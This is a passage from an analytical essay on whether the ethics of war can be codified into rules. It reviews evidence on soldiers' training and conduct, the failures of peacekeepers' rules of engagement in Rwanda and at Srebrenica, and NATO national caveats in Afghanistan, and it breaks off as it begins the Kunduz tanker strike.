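Most of these experiments measure perception or physical control rather than moral judgment. Someone who starts to pull the trigger, sees that the man is holding a phone and cannot stop in time already knows that he should not shoot. Someone else may mistake the phone for a pistol. If the court was right to reject Conde's claim of self-defence, his mistake was one of moral judgment. He knew that a boy had taken his sunglasses, and he fired anyway, remarking afterwards that at least the boys would have a headache.

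A simulator's designer decides beforehand which figures are attackers, and the score measures how well the trainee's shots match those labels. A machine with good sensors could get an excellent score, and it would not have a soldier's difficulty cancelling a shot once the trigger finger has started to move. This supports Arkin's argument that machines might make fewer errors than soldiers. But a high score would not show that anyone had codified moral judgment, because the designer made the moral decisions when labelling the figures.

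Drilling soldiers to respond to a few cues seems to be enough when the main question is whether someone is holding a weapon. It helps much less when an Afghan shepherd talks on his phone as a convoy leaves its base. He has no weapon to spot, and a drill would help only if someone had already decided what his phone call meant.

Martins's scenarios are better evidence for the anti-codifiability thesis, since they teach soldiers things that are not in the text of RAMP. They support Hooker's modest claim that applying a rule can take judgment. But they leave open whether some set of rules could be enough, because the commander keeps adding rules that cover these lessons. Martins expected soldiers to handle situations that no exercise had anticipated, but he based his proposal for RAMP on learning theory and past incidents, without a trial to show that they could.

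## What surveys and field studies show about soldiers' use of the rules

Few researchers have run the kind of field trial that Martins's proposal lacked, for any form of training in the rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and other organisations teach international humanitarian law (IHL), another name for the law of armed conflict, to hundreds of thousands of soldiers and fighters every year. Yet little systematic quantitative research has examined whether this affects their behaviour in battle, according to Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?*

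Existing studies measure three different things: whether soldiers know the rules, whether they accept them, and whether they act on them. A soldier may know his card forbids looting, think the rule is silly, and obey it because his sergeant is watching. Another may believe in sparing civilians and still kick one after a friend has died.

### Knowing the rules

No public study seems to have tested soldiers on what their rules of engagement card allows and then compared their scores with their conduct, though knowledge should be the easiest thing to test. *The Efficacy of the U.S. Army's Law of War Training Program* (Articles of War, 2020), by the law professor Chris Jenks, argues that the Army could say how many soldiers had attended the training but not whether it prevented violations.

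Jenks also thinks the basic course covers the easy part. Its "Soldiers' Rules", such as not stealing and not harming enemies who surrender, have clear right answers. But they do not settle how certain troops fighting insurgents in a city must be that someone is a target, so a soldier could get full marks in an exam on the rules and still not know when to shoot.

There is some indirect evidence that soldiers learn their rules of engagement, since British soldiers' accounts to Gaston of what they were allowed to do changed when Britain changed its rules in 2007. But soldiers may misunderstand the rules' legal status, as the MP Andrew Robathan did with Northern Ireland's Yellow Card.

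The US Army has since allowed junior commanders to skip law-of-war training, according to Corn's *Making law of war training optional is a recipe for disaster*. Researchers might now be able to compare units that kept the training with units that dropped it. However, commanders who kept it probably cared more about the law to begin with, which would make the training look more effective than it was.

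### What soldiers in Iraq reported

The best-known figures come from the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which surveyed soldiers and Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* that this was the first survey in the series to cover battlefield ethics. About four in ten respondents said they would allow torture to save the life of a fellow service member.

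Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to the Sun Journal. The 2003 Iraq card had required troops to treat civilians this way. Some who did not agree may have been neutral, but many troops evidently had not accepted the rule.

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports what 1,320 soldiers said about conduct. Thirty-seven per cent said they had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces. Thirteen per cent said they had damaged or destroyed private property "when it was not necessary", and 6 per cent said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant when it was not necessary. Eleven per cent said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and 6 per cent said that members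 ignored them.

These figures are hard to interpret. Soldiers decided for themselves what was necessary, so a soldier who thought all his kicks were justified could truthfully report no unnecessary ones. Several soldiers may have been describing the same incident when they answered about their unit. The published questions on conduct also don't cover shooting at someone the rules protected, which is far more serious than cursing.

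The Army's acting surgeon general told reporters that soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants (*U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse*, 2007). The results support Arkin's point about anger, but they provide little evidence about how well soldiers choose targets.

A year later another team collected 2,279 anonymous questionnaires in Iraq. The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) records that soldiers rated their ethics training more highly than in 2006 but admitted to about as much misconduct. The share who said their unit modified the rules of engagement fell from 11 to 8 per cent. Soldiers were no more willing to report a comrade's misconduct, and on some questions they were less willing.

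### Ethics training during a deployment

After the 2007 survey, an American division commander in Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. Senior leaders taught their immediate subordinates, who then taught theirs. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used film clips to prompt discussion. In one clip, from *Black Hawk Down*, soldiers must work out whether a child is a combatant. Leaders followed a script but could relate it to problems their unit was facing.

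Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500. They surveyed 397 soldiers a few months before the training and 421 soldiers three to four months after it.

| Soldiers' answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Met an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
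| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Said unit members "modified" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Said unit members "ignored" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Would report a comrade for violating the rules of engagement | 37.3% | 62.0% |

The declines in hitting and in modifying or ignoring the rules were small enough to be due to chance. Only 13 soldiers before the training and 11 after it said their unit ignored the rules, so the survey could easily have missed a modest improvement. The clearest change concerning the rules of engagement was in what soldiers said they would do about violations.

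The study had no control group, so something other than the training may have improved the answers. Warner and colleagues reply that, across Iraq, soldiers who had been there longer generally reported worse conduct. The 2007 survey found an improvement in the last four months of a deployment, but the follow-up mostly covered earlier months. The second group had also seen somewhat more combat, which should have made its conduct worse. Soldiers may still have given the answers their officers had just taught them, though the forms were anonymous.

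The number of soldiers who did not know how to respond fell after an hour's discussion with a platoon leader. This matters for codification because it suggests that guidance could help in at least some of those situations. Many soldiers may only have needed their leader to tell them what he expected. But the published figures do not describe the situations, so it is unclear whether the leaders supplied rules or helped soldiers use their own judgment.

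Combat experience was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds of hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily by about 7 per cent, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. Post-traumatic stress disorder made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for combat experience. However, only 28 soldiers admitted such misconduct, which is too few for a precise estimate.

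### Loyalty and lack of sleep

Canada's military asked similar questions in its Human Dimensions of Operations Survey, which received 2,512 responses from five task forces that served in Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010. Depending on the task force, 73 to 92 per cent said they might or would report comrades to stop them from mistreating noncombatants, and 85 to 97 per cent said they might or would intervene. The American figures are much lower, but they do not include people who said only that they might act.

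Canadian soldiers agreed less with statements that set the law against loyalty to comrades than with statements that did not. Higher-ranking soldiers agreed more with both kinds of statement, which may be because soldiers learn restraint over a career or because the army promotes those who already have it.

Norwegian researchers came closer to observing the decision itself in an exercise they reported in 2001. After five days with almost no sleep, 44 cadets had to attack a camp with realistic human figures as targets. The figures were actually living people, who began moving before the order to fire. The staff had secretly disabled the rifles. Although the cadets presumably all knew not to shoot people on a training range, 26 tried to shoot. Of the 27 who had noticed something odd, 11 tried to shoot anyway, and only one of those who held fire tried to warn the others.

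In a 2010 study of 92 Norwegian cadets, many who reasoned from moral principles when rested relied more on rules when they had not slept. They did not become more self-interested. This somewhat supports the military case for written rules. But the cadets were ranking arguments about hypothetical dilemmas, which is much easier than deciding whether to fire.

### The Red Cross studies

In *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, a study for the ICRC, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) investigated why fighters who accept the law of war still break it. They used a 1999 survey of about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones, and questionnaires from around 100 current or former combatants in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia. They also reviewed earlier research and surveyed ICRC staff.

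People in very different cultures agreed on general principles, such as not attacking civilians. They agreed much less about specific cases, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that neither knowing the law nor believing in it ensures that a fighter will obey it. Fighters conform to their group, defer to their superiors, and find reasons why their victims deserve what happens to them. Violations seemed to result more often from a lack of clear orders against them, or from tacit permission, than from orders to commit them.

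Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard therefore rejected the idea that a combatant is morally autonomous. They advised the ICRC to emphasise legal norms over the values behind them, and called for training, strict orders and punishment. They argued that a fighter can stretch his values to excuse an atrocity but cannot make it legal, so a norm provides "an easily identifiable red line".

That would support codifying combat ethics, but it applies better to some rules than others. The line between lawful and unlawful conduct is easy to identify for killing prisoners but much harder for civilians who help the enemy, where the law itself is in dispute. The study also did not observe conduct. Its term "application" of norms refers to what people said they intended to do.

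In 2018 the ICRC reconsidered its 2004 recommendation to build the law into doctrine. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* explains that Fiona Terry and Brian McQuinn wrote the new study from the findings of a small group of scholars, at a time when more armed groups were decentralised. The abstract of the ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint in War* notes that the 2004 recommendation was meant for hierarchical forces. A militia without a working chain of command has nobody to issue or enforce such doctrine.

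Terry and McQuinn also found that rules and orders were not enough even in regular armies. Junior sergeants strongly influenced their soldiers, and the law had more effect when soldiers saw it as part of their professional honour. *This is who we are* (Trew, 2025) describes the finding as one law with many motivations for complying. The finding undermines the earlier dismissal of fighters' moral agency, but it does not show that appeals to honour work better than orders, because a synthesis of research on such different groups cannot easily measure how much each contributes.

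### Officers and their units

Bell, a researcher at the ICRC, has tried to follow the effects of training from the classroom to the battlefield. He surveyed 1,126 trainee US Army officers, each at either the beginning or the end of training. Some were at West Point, the four-year military academy, some were on part-time courses at civilian universities, and some were on a three-month course.

One question was whether respondents would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. New trainees were generally ambivalent or put their own troops first. Cadets finishing at West Point gave priority to civilians, while the views of those finishing the other courses had changed little or not at all. Civilian students' views did not change during university.

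Bell attributes the difference to more intensive training in IHL, a term he uses for both law and military ethics. In his journal article on the research, he found that West Point's additional legal instruction did not seem to explain the shift, and he credited the academy's more intense socialisation, which included ethics simulations and discussions with combat veterans. Because he compared different people at the start and end of training, some of the shift may also reflect who dropped out.

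Bell then surveyed Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their unit leaders. According to the veterans, West Point graduates enforced international humanitarian law more than other officers did, but were no stricter about other rules. They also seemed to put more emphasis on ethics and civilian protection, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Units whose leaders stressed ethics gave civilians much higher priority, even after Bell accounted for discipline, morale, enemy threat and time under fire.

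But the same veteran described both the leader and the unit, so one who was proud of his platoon might rate both highly. Bell does not compare the answers with records of civilian casualties. The ICRC's summary of his full report adds that soldiers' concern for their own side's safety and for military advantage works against restraint.

### Why soldiers comply

Soldiers might follow their rules because the text is clear, their leaders insist, they see themselves as honourable professionals, or they fear punishment. The studies do not separate these explanations well.

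The best evidence that changing written rules changes behaviour comes from the British soldiers' answers to Gaston and the fall in civilian deaths around the time of McChrystal's 2009 directive, though commanders were also pressing for restraint. The wording of the rules probably doesn't explain why soldiers in Warner's brigade who had seen more combat behaved worse, since the whole brigade presumably had much the same rules.

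Warner and colleagues credit the discussions with leaders for the improvement in that brigade. But the programme also included legal instruction, conversation among comrades, and a clear sign that the general was paying attention. Any of these might have helped, and the general's attention could have worked by making punishment seem more likely. An army could help test whether leaders make the difference by having officers teach the script to one battalion and a lawyer teach it to another.

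In *Honor, not law* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012), the Navy lawyer Gabriel Bradley favours appeals to identity, arguing that soldiers fear dishonour in front of their comrades more than future punishment. Bell's results don't clearly support him. Bell asked veterans, in a single question, whether a leader had said that protecting civilians mattered because of "who we are as American soldiers" or because it was "the right thing to do". A veteran who agreed could have been describing an appeal to identity or to morality, and in either case it came from a leader.

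Bradley also reports that military lawyers often hear soldiers say, "I'd rather be judged by 12 than carried by six." None of these studies compared units that faced different risks of punishment. In 2007, only 41 per cent of soldiers in Iraq said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Even that rate could deter killings, because if eight witnesses each decided independently, the chance that at least one would report a killing would be more than 98 per cent. But members of a squad that keeps quiet do so together, and a survey of individuals cannot show how often that happens.

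### Shots that nobody fired

Soldiers' decisions not to fire are rarely recorded. If a soldier lets a speeding car through a checkpoint and no one is hurt, there is usually no investigation to establish whether the soldier remembered the rules, recognised the driver, or froze. A count of shootings is also hard to interpret without a count of the cars that approached and were not fired on.

An army could film every warning at its checkpoints and ask reviewers to judge what the rules allowed, without telling them how each encounter ended. Outside researchers could check the results only if they could see the rules, which are often secret. Australia did let the ICRC study law and ethics training in its army, a less sensitive task than reviewing shootings. Bell and a co-author, writing for Good Authority, call this a rare degree of openness.

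Heller's test would allow an autonomous weapon only if it obeyed the law at least as well as soldiers would. The test is hard to apply because nobody has figures for how often soldiers consider a target and decline to attack it, although engineers could make the weapon log every such decision.

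## Peacekeepers' rules in Rwanda and Srebrenica

United Nations peacekeepers mostly held their fire while others committed genocide in Rwanda in 1994 and at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, in 1995. Investigators have reconstructed both failures to use force almost hour by hour, and critics have often blamed the peacekeepers' rules of engagement. If the rules were the cause, better drafting might have saved many lives.

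In December 1999, the United Nations published an independent inquiry, led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, into its actions in Rwanda. A month earlier, Secretary-General Kofi Annan had issued the United Nations' report on Bosnia, *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999). Annan had run the UN's peacekeeping department during most of the Bosnian war and throughout the Rwandan genocide, so he was partly judging himself, though he was not lenient.

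### Paragraph 17

The UN mission in Rwanda, UNAMIR, arrived in late 1993 to help carry out a peace agreement between the Hutu-dominated government and a mainly Tutsi rebel force. On 23 November its commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, sent draft rules of engagement to UN headquarters in New York. Paragraph 17 warned of ethnically or politically motivated crimes, such as executions and attacks on refugees, that would "morally and legally require UNAMIR to use all available means to halt them".

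Most rules of engagement permit force, but this one required it, on openly moral grounds. It also needed little interpretation in the worst cases. An officer might have been unsure of the motive for a single murder, but could hardly have doubted the motive of militiamen who stopped people at a roadblock and killed the Tutsi.

Headquarters never formally replied to the draft rules. General Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser, told the inquiry that he thought the draft was good, but that headquarters regarded it as guidelines and had no procedure for approving such documents. Dallaire took the silence as approval, which the inquiry considered reasonable. Another senior officer in the mission said he ignored the rules because they did not fit reality.

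The inquiry's report is inconsistent about the peacekeepers' rules of engagement. One passage says they allowed force only in self-defence, and another says they also allowed action to prevent crimes against humanity. If investigators with access to the archives could not give one clear account, a lieutenant in Kigali had little chance of knowing what he was allowed to do.

### "Not to fire until fired upon"

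In January 1994 an informant in the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia, told the mission about a hidden store of at least 135 weapons. He said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the best equipped in the mission. Dallaire told New York he intended to act within 36 hours.

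Annan's department refused. The Security Council had authorised UNAMIR to contribute to security in Kigali within a weapons-secure area "established by the parties". Dallaire thought this mandate allowed a raid, while officials in New York thought it left searches to the Rwandan authorities. They told him that the overriding consideration was to avoid "a course of action that might lead to the use of force".

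The wording mattered here, but a clearer text would probably not have helped Dallaire. The United States had proposed amendments that weakened the mission's role in disarming civilians, and the Council had adopted a narrower mandate than the Secretary-General recommended. A mandate that plainly stated what Council members wanted might have forbidden the raid. The inquiry criticised officials for failing to tell the Council how dangerous the limits on the mandate had become, but it did not criticise New York's reading of the mandate.

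On the evening of 6 April someone shot down the Rwandan president's plane. Within hours soldiers and militiamen were setting up roadblocks, and by morning they were hunting politicians. At about 9.20 Dallaire telephoned Iqbal Riza, Annan's deputy, to say that he might have to use force to save the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. According to Dallaire's report, Riza told him that UNAMIR was not to fire until fired upon, a condition that did not appear in paragraph 17 of its rules of engagement.

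By then the lieutenant leading the Belgian guards at the prime minister's house had reported that about 20 Rwandan soldiers had surrounded them and were demanding their weapons. His commander first told him not to hand them over. When he heard that the Rwandans had already disarmed four of the guards, the commander let the lieutenant surrender the remaining weapons if he thought it necessary. Rwandan soldiers took the group to an army camp, where they beat and killed ten Belgians. Other soldiers found the prime minister hiding nearby and shot her.

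A rule that lets peacekeepers fire only after they are fired on gives little help to men whom a larger group is surrounding and disarming. It also doesn't protect people whose killers avoid shooting at peacekeepers. Elsewhere in the city, Ghanaian guards fled from a minister's home before soldiers murdered him and his family. The wife of a senior judge said that his UN guards stood talking to the soldiers who had come for him while the guards' weapons lay on a table. The inquiry concluded that the rules would have allowed the guards to resist in such cases, although the attackers could have overwhelmed these small posts.

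### What UNAMIR could have done

UNAMIR had about 2,500 troops. It had received eight of the 22 armoured personnel carriers it requested, and only five were roadworthy. Ammunition was short, and most units had enough drinking water for a day or two. Within days the Bangladeshi contingent was no longer obeying orders from Dallaire's headquarters. Dallaire believed he had no force capable of rescuing the Belgians. Carlsson's inquiry thought that 2,500 soldiers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, but that these soldiers were too badly equipped and organised to do so.

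Lack of means does not fully explain the peacekeepers' conduct in Rwanda, since officials evidently could relax the mandate when they wanted to. On 9 April UN headquarters told Dallaire that he could use his discretion to exceed his mandate if essential for evacuating foreigners, though he was still to fight only in self-defence. Two days later Belgian troops left a school where about 2,000 people had taken refuge, apparently without an order from Dallaire. Soldiers and militiamen waiting outside then massacred many of those left behind.

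Belgium then withdrew its contingent and lobbied for the whole mission to leave. On 21 April the Council cut UNAMIR to about 270 people. On 17 May it reversed itself and authorised a force of 5,500. But by 25 July, after the genocide had ended and about 800,000 people had died, governments had supplied only enough troops to bring the force to 550.

When UNAMIR sent its draft rules to New York again after the killing began, headquarters did not object to paragraph 17. Later versions of the rules, for the enlarged mission, did not include that paragraph.

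### A mandate to deter

In Bosnia the Security Council wrote the ambiguity into the mandate itself. In 1993 it declared six "safe areas", including Srebrenica, an enclave of mostly Bosnian Muslims, or Bosniacs, surrounded by the Bosnian Serb army. Resolution 836 told the UN force, UNPROFOR, to "deter attacks" on these areas, and the drafters deliberately avoided the words "protect" and "defend". The resolution allowed UNPROFOR, "acting in self-defence", to use force if anyone bombarded the safe areas, sent armed men into them, or deliberately obstructed UN troops and aid convoys.

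The words "acting in self-defence" can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, they restrict everything else in the sentence, so peacekeepers may shoot only to save themselves, and the reference to bombardments of a town adds very little. On the broader reading, the list of triggers explains what self-defence covers, so peacekeepers may also shoot to stop an attack on the town. Hungary told the Council that it had voted for the broader reading, and Russia said something similar. UN staff initially gave UNPROFOR fairly broad instructions, but in May 1995 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali argued for the narrow reading.

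UNPROFOR's commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks through strength. The Security Council instead approved a "light option" of 7,600, which relied on the threat of NATO air power.

By July 1995 the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica was short of soldiers and fuel. According to the United Nations report, it had deployed about 600 people there, half of them infantry, but Serb forces had since stopped some 150 soldiers from returning from leave. They had also cut off the battalion's fuel in February, so it patrolled on foot. About 150 fighting men were left to face some 2,000 Serb troops with tanks and artillery.

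### The air support requests

The attack began on 6 July. Requests for close air support, meaning strikes on forces attacking UN troops, had to pass from the battalion through headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb. The United Nations account counts at least three and possibly five that somebody in this chain turned down. The main ones were:

| Request | Where it stalled | Why |
|---|---|---|
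| 6 July, after a tank fired on an observation post | Sarajevo | The chief of staff believed that air power was a last resort and that the situation did not yet justify it |
| 8 July, after tank and shell fire hit the same post | Sarajevo | He preferred to withdraw the crew |
| 10 July, evening, as Serb infantry approached the town | Zagreb | The force commander feared hitting the wrong people in the dark |
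| 11 July, morning | Between Srebrenica, Tuzla and Sarajevo | Staff disagreed about paperwork and targets, and the fax lines may have failed |

On 9 July, the force commander and the UN's senior envoy in Zagreb had ordered the Dutch to set up "blocking positions" on the roads into town. About 50 soldiers did so with six armoured vehicles. If attacked, they were to fire warning shots first and fight directly only if the Serbs kept coming. UNPROFOR warned the Serbs in writing that an attack on these positions would bring NATO aircraft. The Serbs went round the positions. Annan's report suggests that they may have concluded from the warning that air power would protect only the peacekeepers, and that they could attack the Bosniacs safely. An enemy who learns exactly when a rule permits force can avoid meeting its conditions, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan by dropping their weapons after shooting.

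When Serb infantry appeared on the evening of 10 July, the Dutch fired flares and sent machine-gun fire over their heads for about an hour. The Serbs withdrew for the night. The next morning the battalion sheltered in its bunkers, expecting massive air strikes to begin automatically at about 6.50. Its superiors were waiting for it to report a new attack and ask for close air support. While the battalion and its superiors cleared up the misunderstanding, the aircraft, which had been in the air since 6.00, went back to Italy to refuel.

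The Serbs attacked again at about 11.00. The UN headquarters in Zagreb approved air support at 12.17 by signing a request form it had held since 9 July, so the dispute over that morning's paperwork was irrelevant to its decision. Two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14.40, when Serb troops were already in the town. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister then asked the UN to stop the air strikes, and it did. The Dutch troops had never fired directly at the attackers. Over the following days Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

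### Permission, belief and means

Annan's United Nations assessment concludes that close air support was "clearly warranted" even on the most restrictive reading of the mandate. This is convincing, because the Serbs were firing tank rounds at Dutch posts five days before the town fell, and any reading of "acting in self-defence" covers soldiers under tank fire.

Commanders believed they had much less freedom. The Dutch commander's superiors had told him to avoid confrontation and to put his men's safety ahead of carrying out the mandate. Annan admits that he and other senior officials were deeply reluctant to use air power. They feared that the UN would become a party to the war, lose control of the escalation, disrupt aid deliveries and provoke reprisals. The fear of reprisals was reasonable, since the Serbs had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after air strikes that May.

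The Dutch war-documentation institute, NIOD, gave the battalion more of an excuse. In *Srebrenica Reconstruction, background, consequences and analyses of the fall* (2002), it concluded that an active defence by the Dutch troops would have conflicted with the mandate, the UN's policy of impartiality and the rules of engagement, and that they were too weak for it anyway. This is consistent with Annan's main point, because the rules could have prohibited a ground battle for the town while allowing aircraft to destroy a tank that was shelling Dutch soldiers.

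Nobody can know whether that would have saved Srebrenica. Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister at the time, still thinks NATO action by 10 July might have changed events, according to N1's *Former Dutch defence minister says Srebrenica did not have to fall*. He also regrets never trying to get his troops heavier weapons. The best evidence for his view comes from Serb documents and officials, which indicate that the attack had limited aims at first and that commanders decided to take the whole enclave only after they advanced with unexpected ease.

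On the evening of 11 July, with thousands of refugees in and around the Dutch compound, the acting UN commander in Sarajevo ordered the battalion to "take all reasonable measures to protect refugees and civilians". The battalion's commanders thought the order was clear but believed they could no longer carry it out.

The Dutch Supreme Court took up part of that question in July 2019, in a case brought by relatives of the dead. It held that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully towards about 350 men who were inside the compound and left it with the other refugees on 13 July. By then the soldiers knew that the Serbs might abuse or kill the men, and should have given them the choice of staying. The court estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of escaping the Serbs if they had stayed, and made the state liable for that share of the relatives' losses. The soldiers could have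 offered that choice without permission to shoot, so restrictions on opening fire could not excuse their failure to do so.

### Clearer authority, few responses

The Council soon began to write clearer mandates. In October 1999 it authorised its mission in Sierra Leone to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence", within its capabilities and areas of deployment, and most large missions since then have had similar authority. In 2000 a UN panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi went further, recommending that peacekeepers who witness violence against civilians be presumed to have authority to stop it, within their means. This reversed the default in Rwanda, where officers had looked for permission to act. But commanders must still interpret "imminent", and a reluctant one can usually say he lacked the means.

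In March 2014 the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services published an evaluation of how missions had used this authority. It examined 507 attacks on civilians described in the Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013 and found that missions had responded immediately to only 101, or 20 per cent. Missions almost never used force to protect civilians under attack. The evaluators blamed disagreement in the Council, instructions from contingents' own governments, uncertainty about when to act, and a shortage of troops and transport.

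The 20 per cent figure is an incomplete measure of how well peacekeepers protect people. It leaves out attacks that never happened because armed groups saw a UN patrol, and some of the 507 were probably over before anyone could reach them. In a 2021 review of statistical research, Barbara Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Page Fortna found strong evidence that peacekeeping reduces violence against civilians. Peacekeepers can apparently do much good by being present, but the finding gives little evidence about what they do when deterrence fails.

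Later cases suggest that the problem persists. In February 2016 gunmen attacked a UN camp for displaced people at Malakal, in South Sudan, and killed about 30. A UN board of inquiry found that confusion over command and the rules of engagement had hampered the response, although the mission had an explicit mandate to protect civilians. That July, government soldiers in the capital, Juba, raped and beat aid workers at a compound about a kilometre from a UN base. The victims called for help, but no peacekeepers came. The Secretary-General dismissed the force commander after an investigation.

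The UN force in eastern Congo has had still broader authority. Since 2013 the Security Council has allowed one of its brigades to attack armed groups without waiting for a threat to civilians. In January 2025 peacekeepers used their authority to fight the Rwandan-backed M23 rebels and lost several soldiers, but they were too weak to stop the rebels from capturing the city of Goma.

### Would a stricter code have helped?

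Bad drafting explains part of what happened in both places. "Acting in self-defence" and "established by the parties" each gave cautious officials a reason to refuse. But the vagueness was useful to the governments that wrote these phrases, because they could vote together without deciding how much they were willing to risk. A programmer coding resolution 836 would have had to choose one reading, which the Council would then have had to accept or correct. Turning a mandate into code could therefore expose a disagreement that the prose hides, though governments might respond by choosing the narrow reading.

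Still, most of the crucial decisions did not depend on the vague phrases. Paragraph 17, which Dallaire had written five months earlier, covered the massacres in Kigali, and any version of self-defence covered the tank fire at Srebrenica. The better explanation for the failures is that the people in charge had usable rules but feared the consequences of applying them. This is a problem for the view that moral conduct in war can never be put into a rule. Dallaire's rule was a good one, and the failure to apply it did not result from its being too crude for the facts.

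The two cases also give some support to those who want machines to apply the rules. The strictest instruction in either case was to fire only when fired upon. At Srebrenica, a program following it would have improved on human caution by calling for air support at 12.55 on 6 July, when a tank round hit the wall of an observation post. The Serbs had not yet captured any Dutch soldiers in this attack, and they may not yet have decided to take the town. In Kigali, the same program would have let soldiers lead the judge away, just as his guards did, as long as the soldiers did not shoot at the guards.

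A machine programmed with paragraph 17 instead would have been required to act in Kigali, but it would not have had a complete plan. UNAMIR received hundreds of calls for help and had five working armoured vehicles. The phrase "all available means" does not specify whether to send them to the prime minister, who might have calmed the country by radio, or to a school with 2,000 people in it. Someone would have had to add an order of priority, and governments would have had to supply more vehicles. The officials who dropped paragraph 17 from the later rules could also have deleted it from the program.

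## National caveats in coalitions

A *national caveat* is a limit that a state sets on what its troops may do in a coalition. United Nations evaluators partly blamed peacekeepers' failure to protect civilians on instructions from the troops' own governments, and NATO members give their troops such instructions too. In Afghanistan, caveats meant that soldiers fighting the same enemy under the same commander had different rules.

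### How a coalition agrees its rules

NATO decides by consensus, so its common rules must be acceptable to every member. A reluctant member can stay out of an operation, choose what to contribute, or take part with caveats, as the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman explain in *NATO at War* (2014). According to an account quoted in Saideman and Auerswald's *Comparing Caveats*, NATO wrote its plan for Afghanistan broadly enough for countries to opt in or out of particular rules of engagement.

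Germany added "Special Remarks" to NATO's document. These prohibited lethal force unless an attack was taking place or imminent, so Germany gave up NATO's measures against hostile intent that fell short of an imminent attack.

Each contingent also had a "red card" holder, an officer who could tell the coalition's commander that his country would not take part in an operation. Sometimes his instructions determined the decision, sometimes he used his own judgment, and often he had to consult his government first.

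NATO generals put the number of known caveats in Afghanistan at 50 to 80. Others were unwritten, and commanders might discover them only when a contingent refused a task. Some units also avoided operations that they thought would cause a political row at home.

Many caveats restricted where troops could go. German troops could rarely leave the north without their defence minister's permission, so when an Afghan battalion they were training went to fight in the south, its German mentors stayed behind. French mentors could go with their battalion after a call to Paris. According to Canadian officers, one French team and its Afghan battalion arrived about a day late after a prison break in 2008 because they had to wait for permission.

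A machine could easily apply a regional boundary, but Canada's guidance for its troops in Kabul would have been harder to program. From December 2003, their commander needed approval from headquarters in Ottawa before any operation that might expose them to "a higher degree of risk", and the answer could take 24 hours or more. When the Canadian general Rick Hillier commanded the NATO-led force in 2004, he had to call Ottawa to overrule the colonel in charge of the Canadian contingent. He often used other countries' troops instead.

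Even without caveats, a European contingent might hold back more than the Americans did, because it took a narrower view of self-defence. Gaston found that extra permissions in the rules of engagement only partly made up for this.

### Why states differed

Saideman and Auerswald explain caveats mainly by how governments make decisions. In a coalition government, several parties have to agree before troops can go, and the less enthusiastic ones can demand conditions. A president or the leader of a single-party government can decide alone, so the caveats depend more on that leader or whoever is trusted with the decision. People who care most about winning impose fewer limits than those who care most about how their troops behave.

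They interviewed about 85 officials and officers and compared the 16 countries with at least 500 troops in Afghanistan. Of the eight they classed as coalition governments, only Denmark had loose caveats. Of the other eight, three had loose caveats throughout, two loosened theirs, one was in between and two had tight ones. Turkey's place among the coalition governments is doubtful, because a single party had governed it since 2002, before NATO took over the force. The pattern holds without Turkey, but it rests on few countries and on the researchers' own ratings of rules they often could not publish.

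Canada shows that individuals matter. General Ray Henault, who headed its armed forces until 2005, remembered the scandal after Canadian soldiers beat a Somali prisoner to death, and he kept tight control. His successor, Hillier, had found the restrictions in the Balkans and Kabul maddening and quickly gave commanders more freedom. This fits the theory, but past experience could also have been used to explain the opposite result, since Somalia could have led either man to favor tight control or more freedom.

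Rival explanations fit the evidence less well. Fear of terrorism does not explain why Spain had tight caveats and Poland had loose ones. If such fear made countries fight harder, Spain's caveats should have been looser than Poland's, because jihadists had killed 191 people in Madrid in 2004 and none in Poland. Public opinion does not explain why Germany had tighter caveats than Poland, since average support for the mission was 38 per cent in Germany and 21 per cent in Poland. National culture changes too slowly to explain Canada's turn in 2005. The two researchers later interviewed more than 250 officials for a book that again stresses the type of government, according to Carleton University's *NATO in Afghanistan*.

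### The tankers at Kunduz

Georg Klein, the German colonel who declared an immediate threat to get aircraft at Kunduz, was responsible for about 1,000 German soldiers. On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked the two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the river, five to seven kilometres from Klein's base, and the insurgents had nearby villagers siphon off fuel to lighten the load. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes what happened next.

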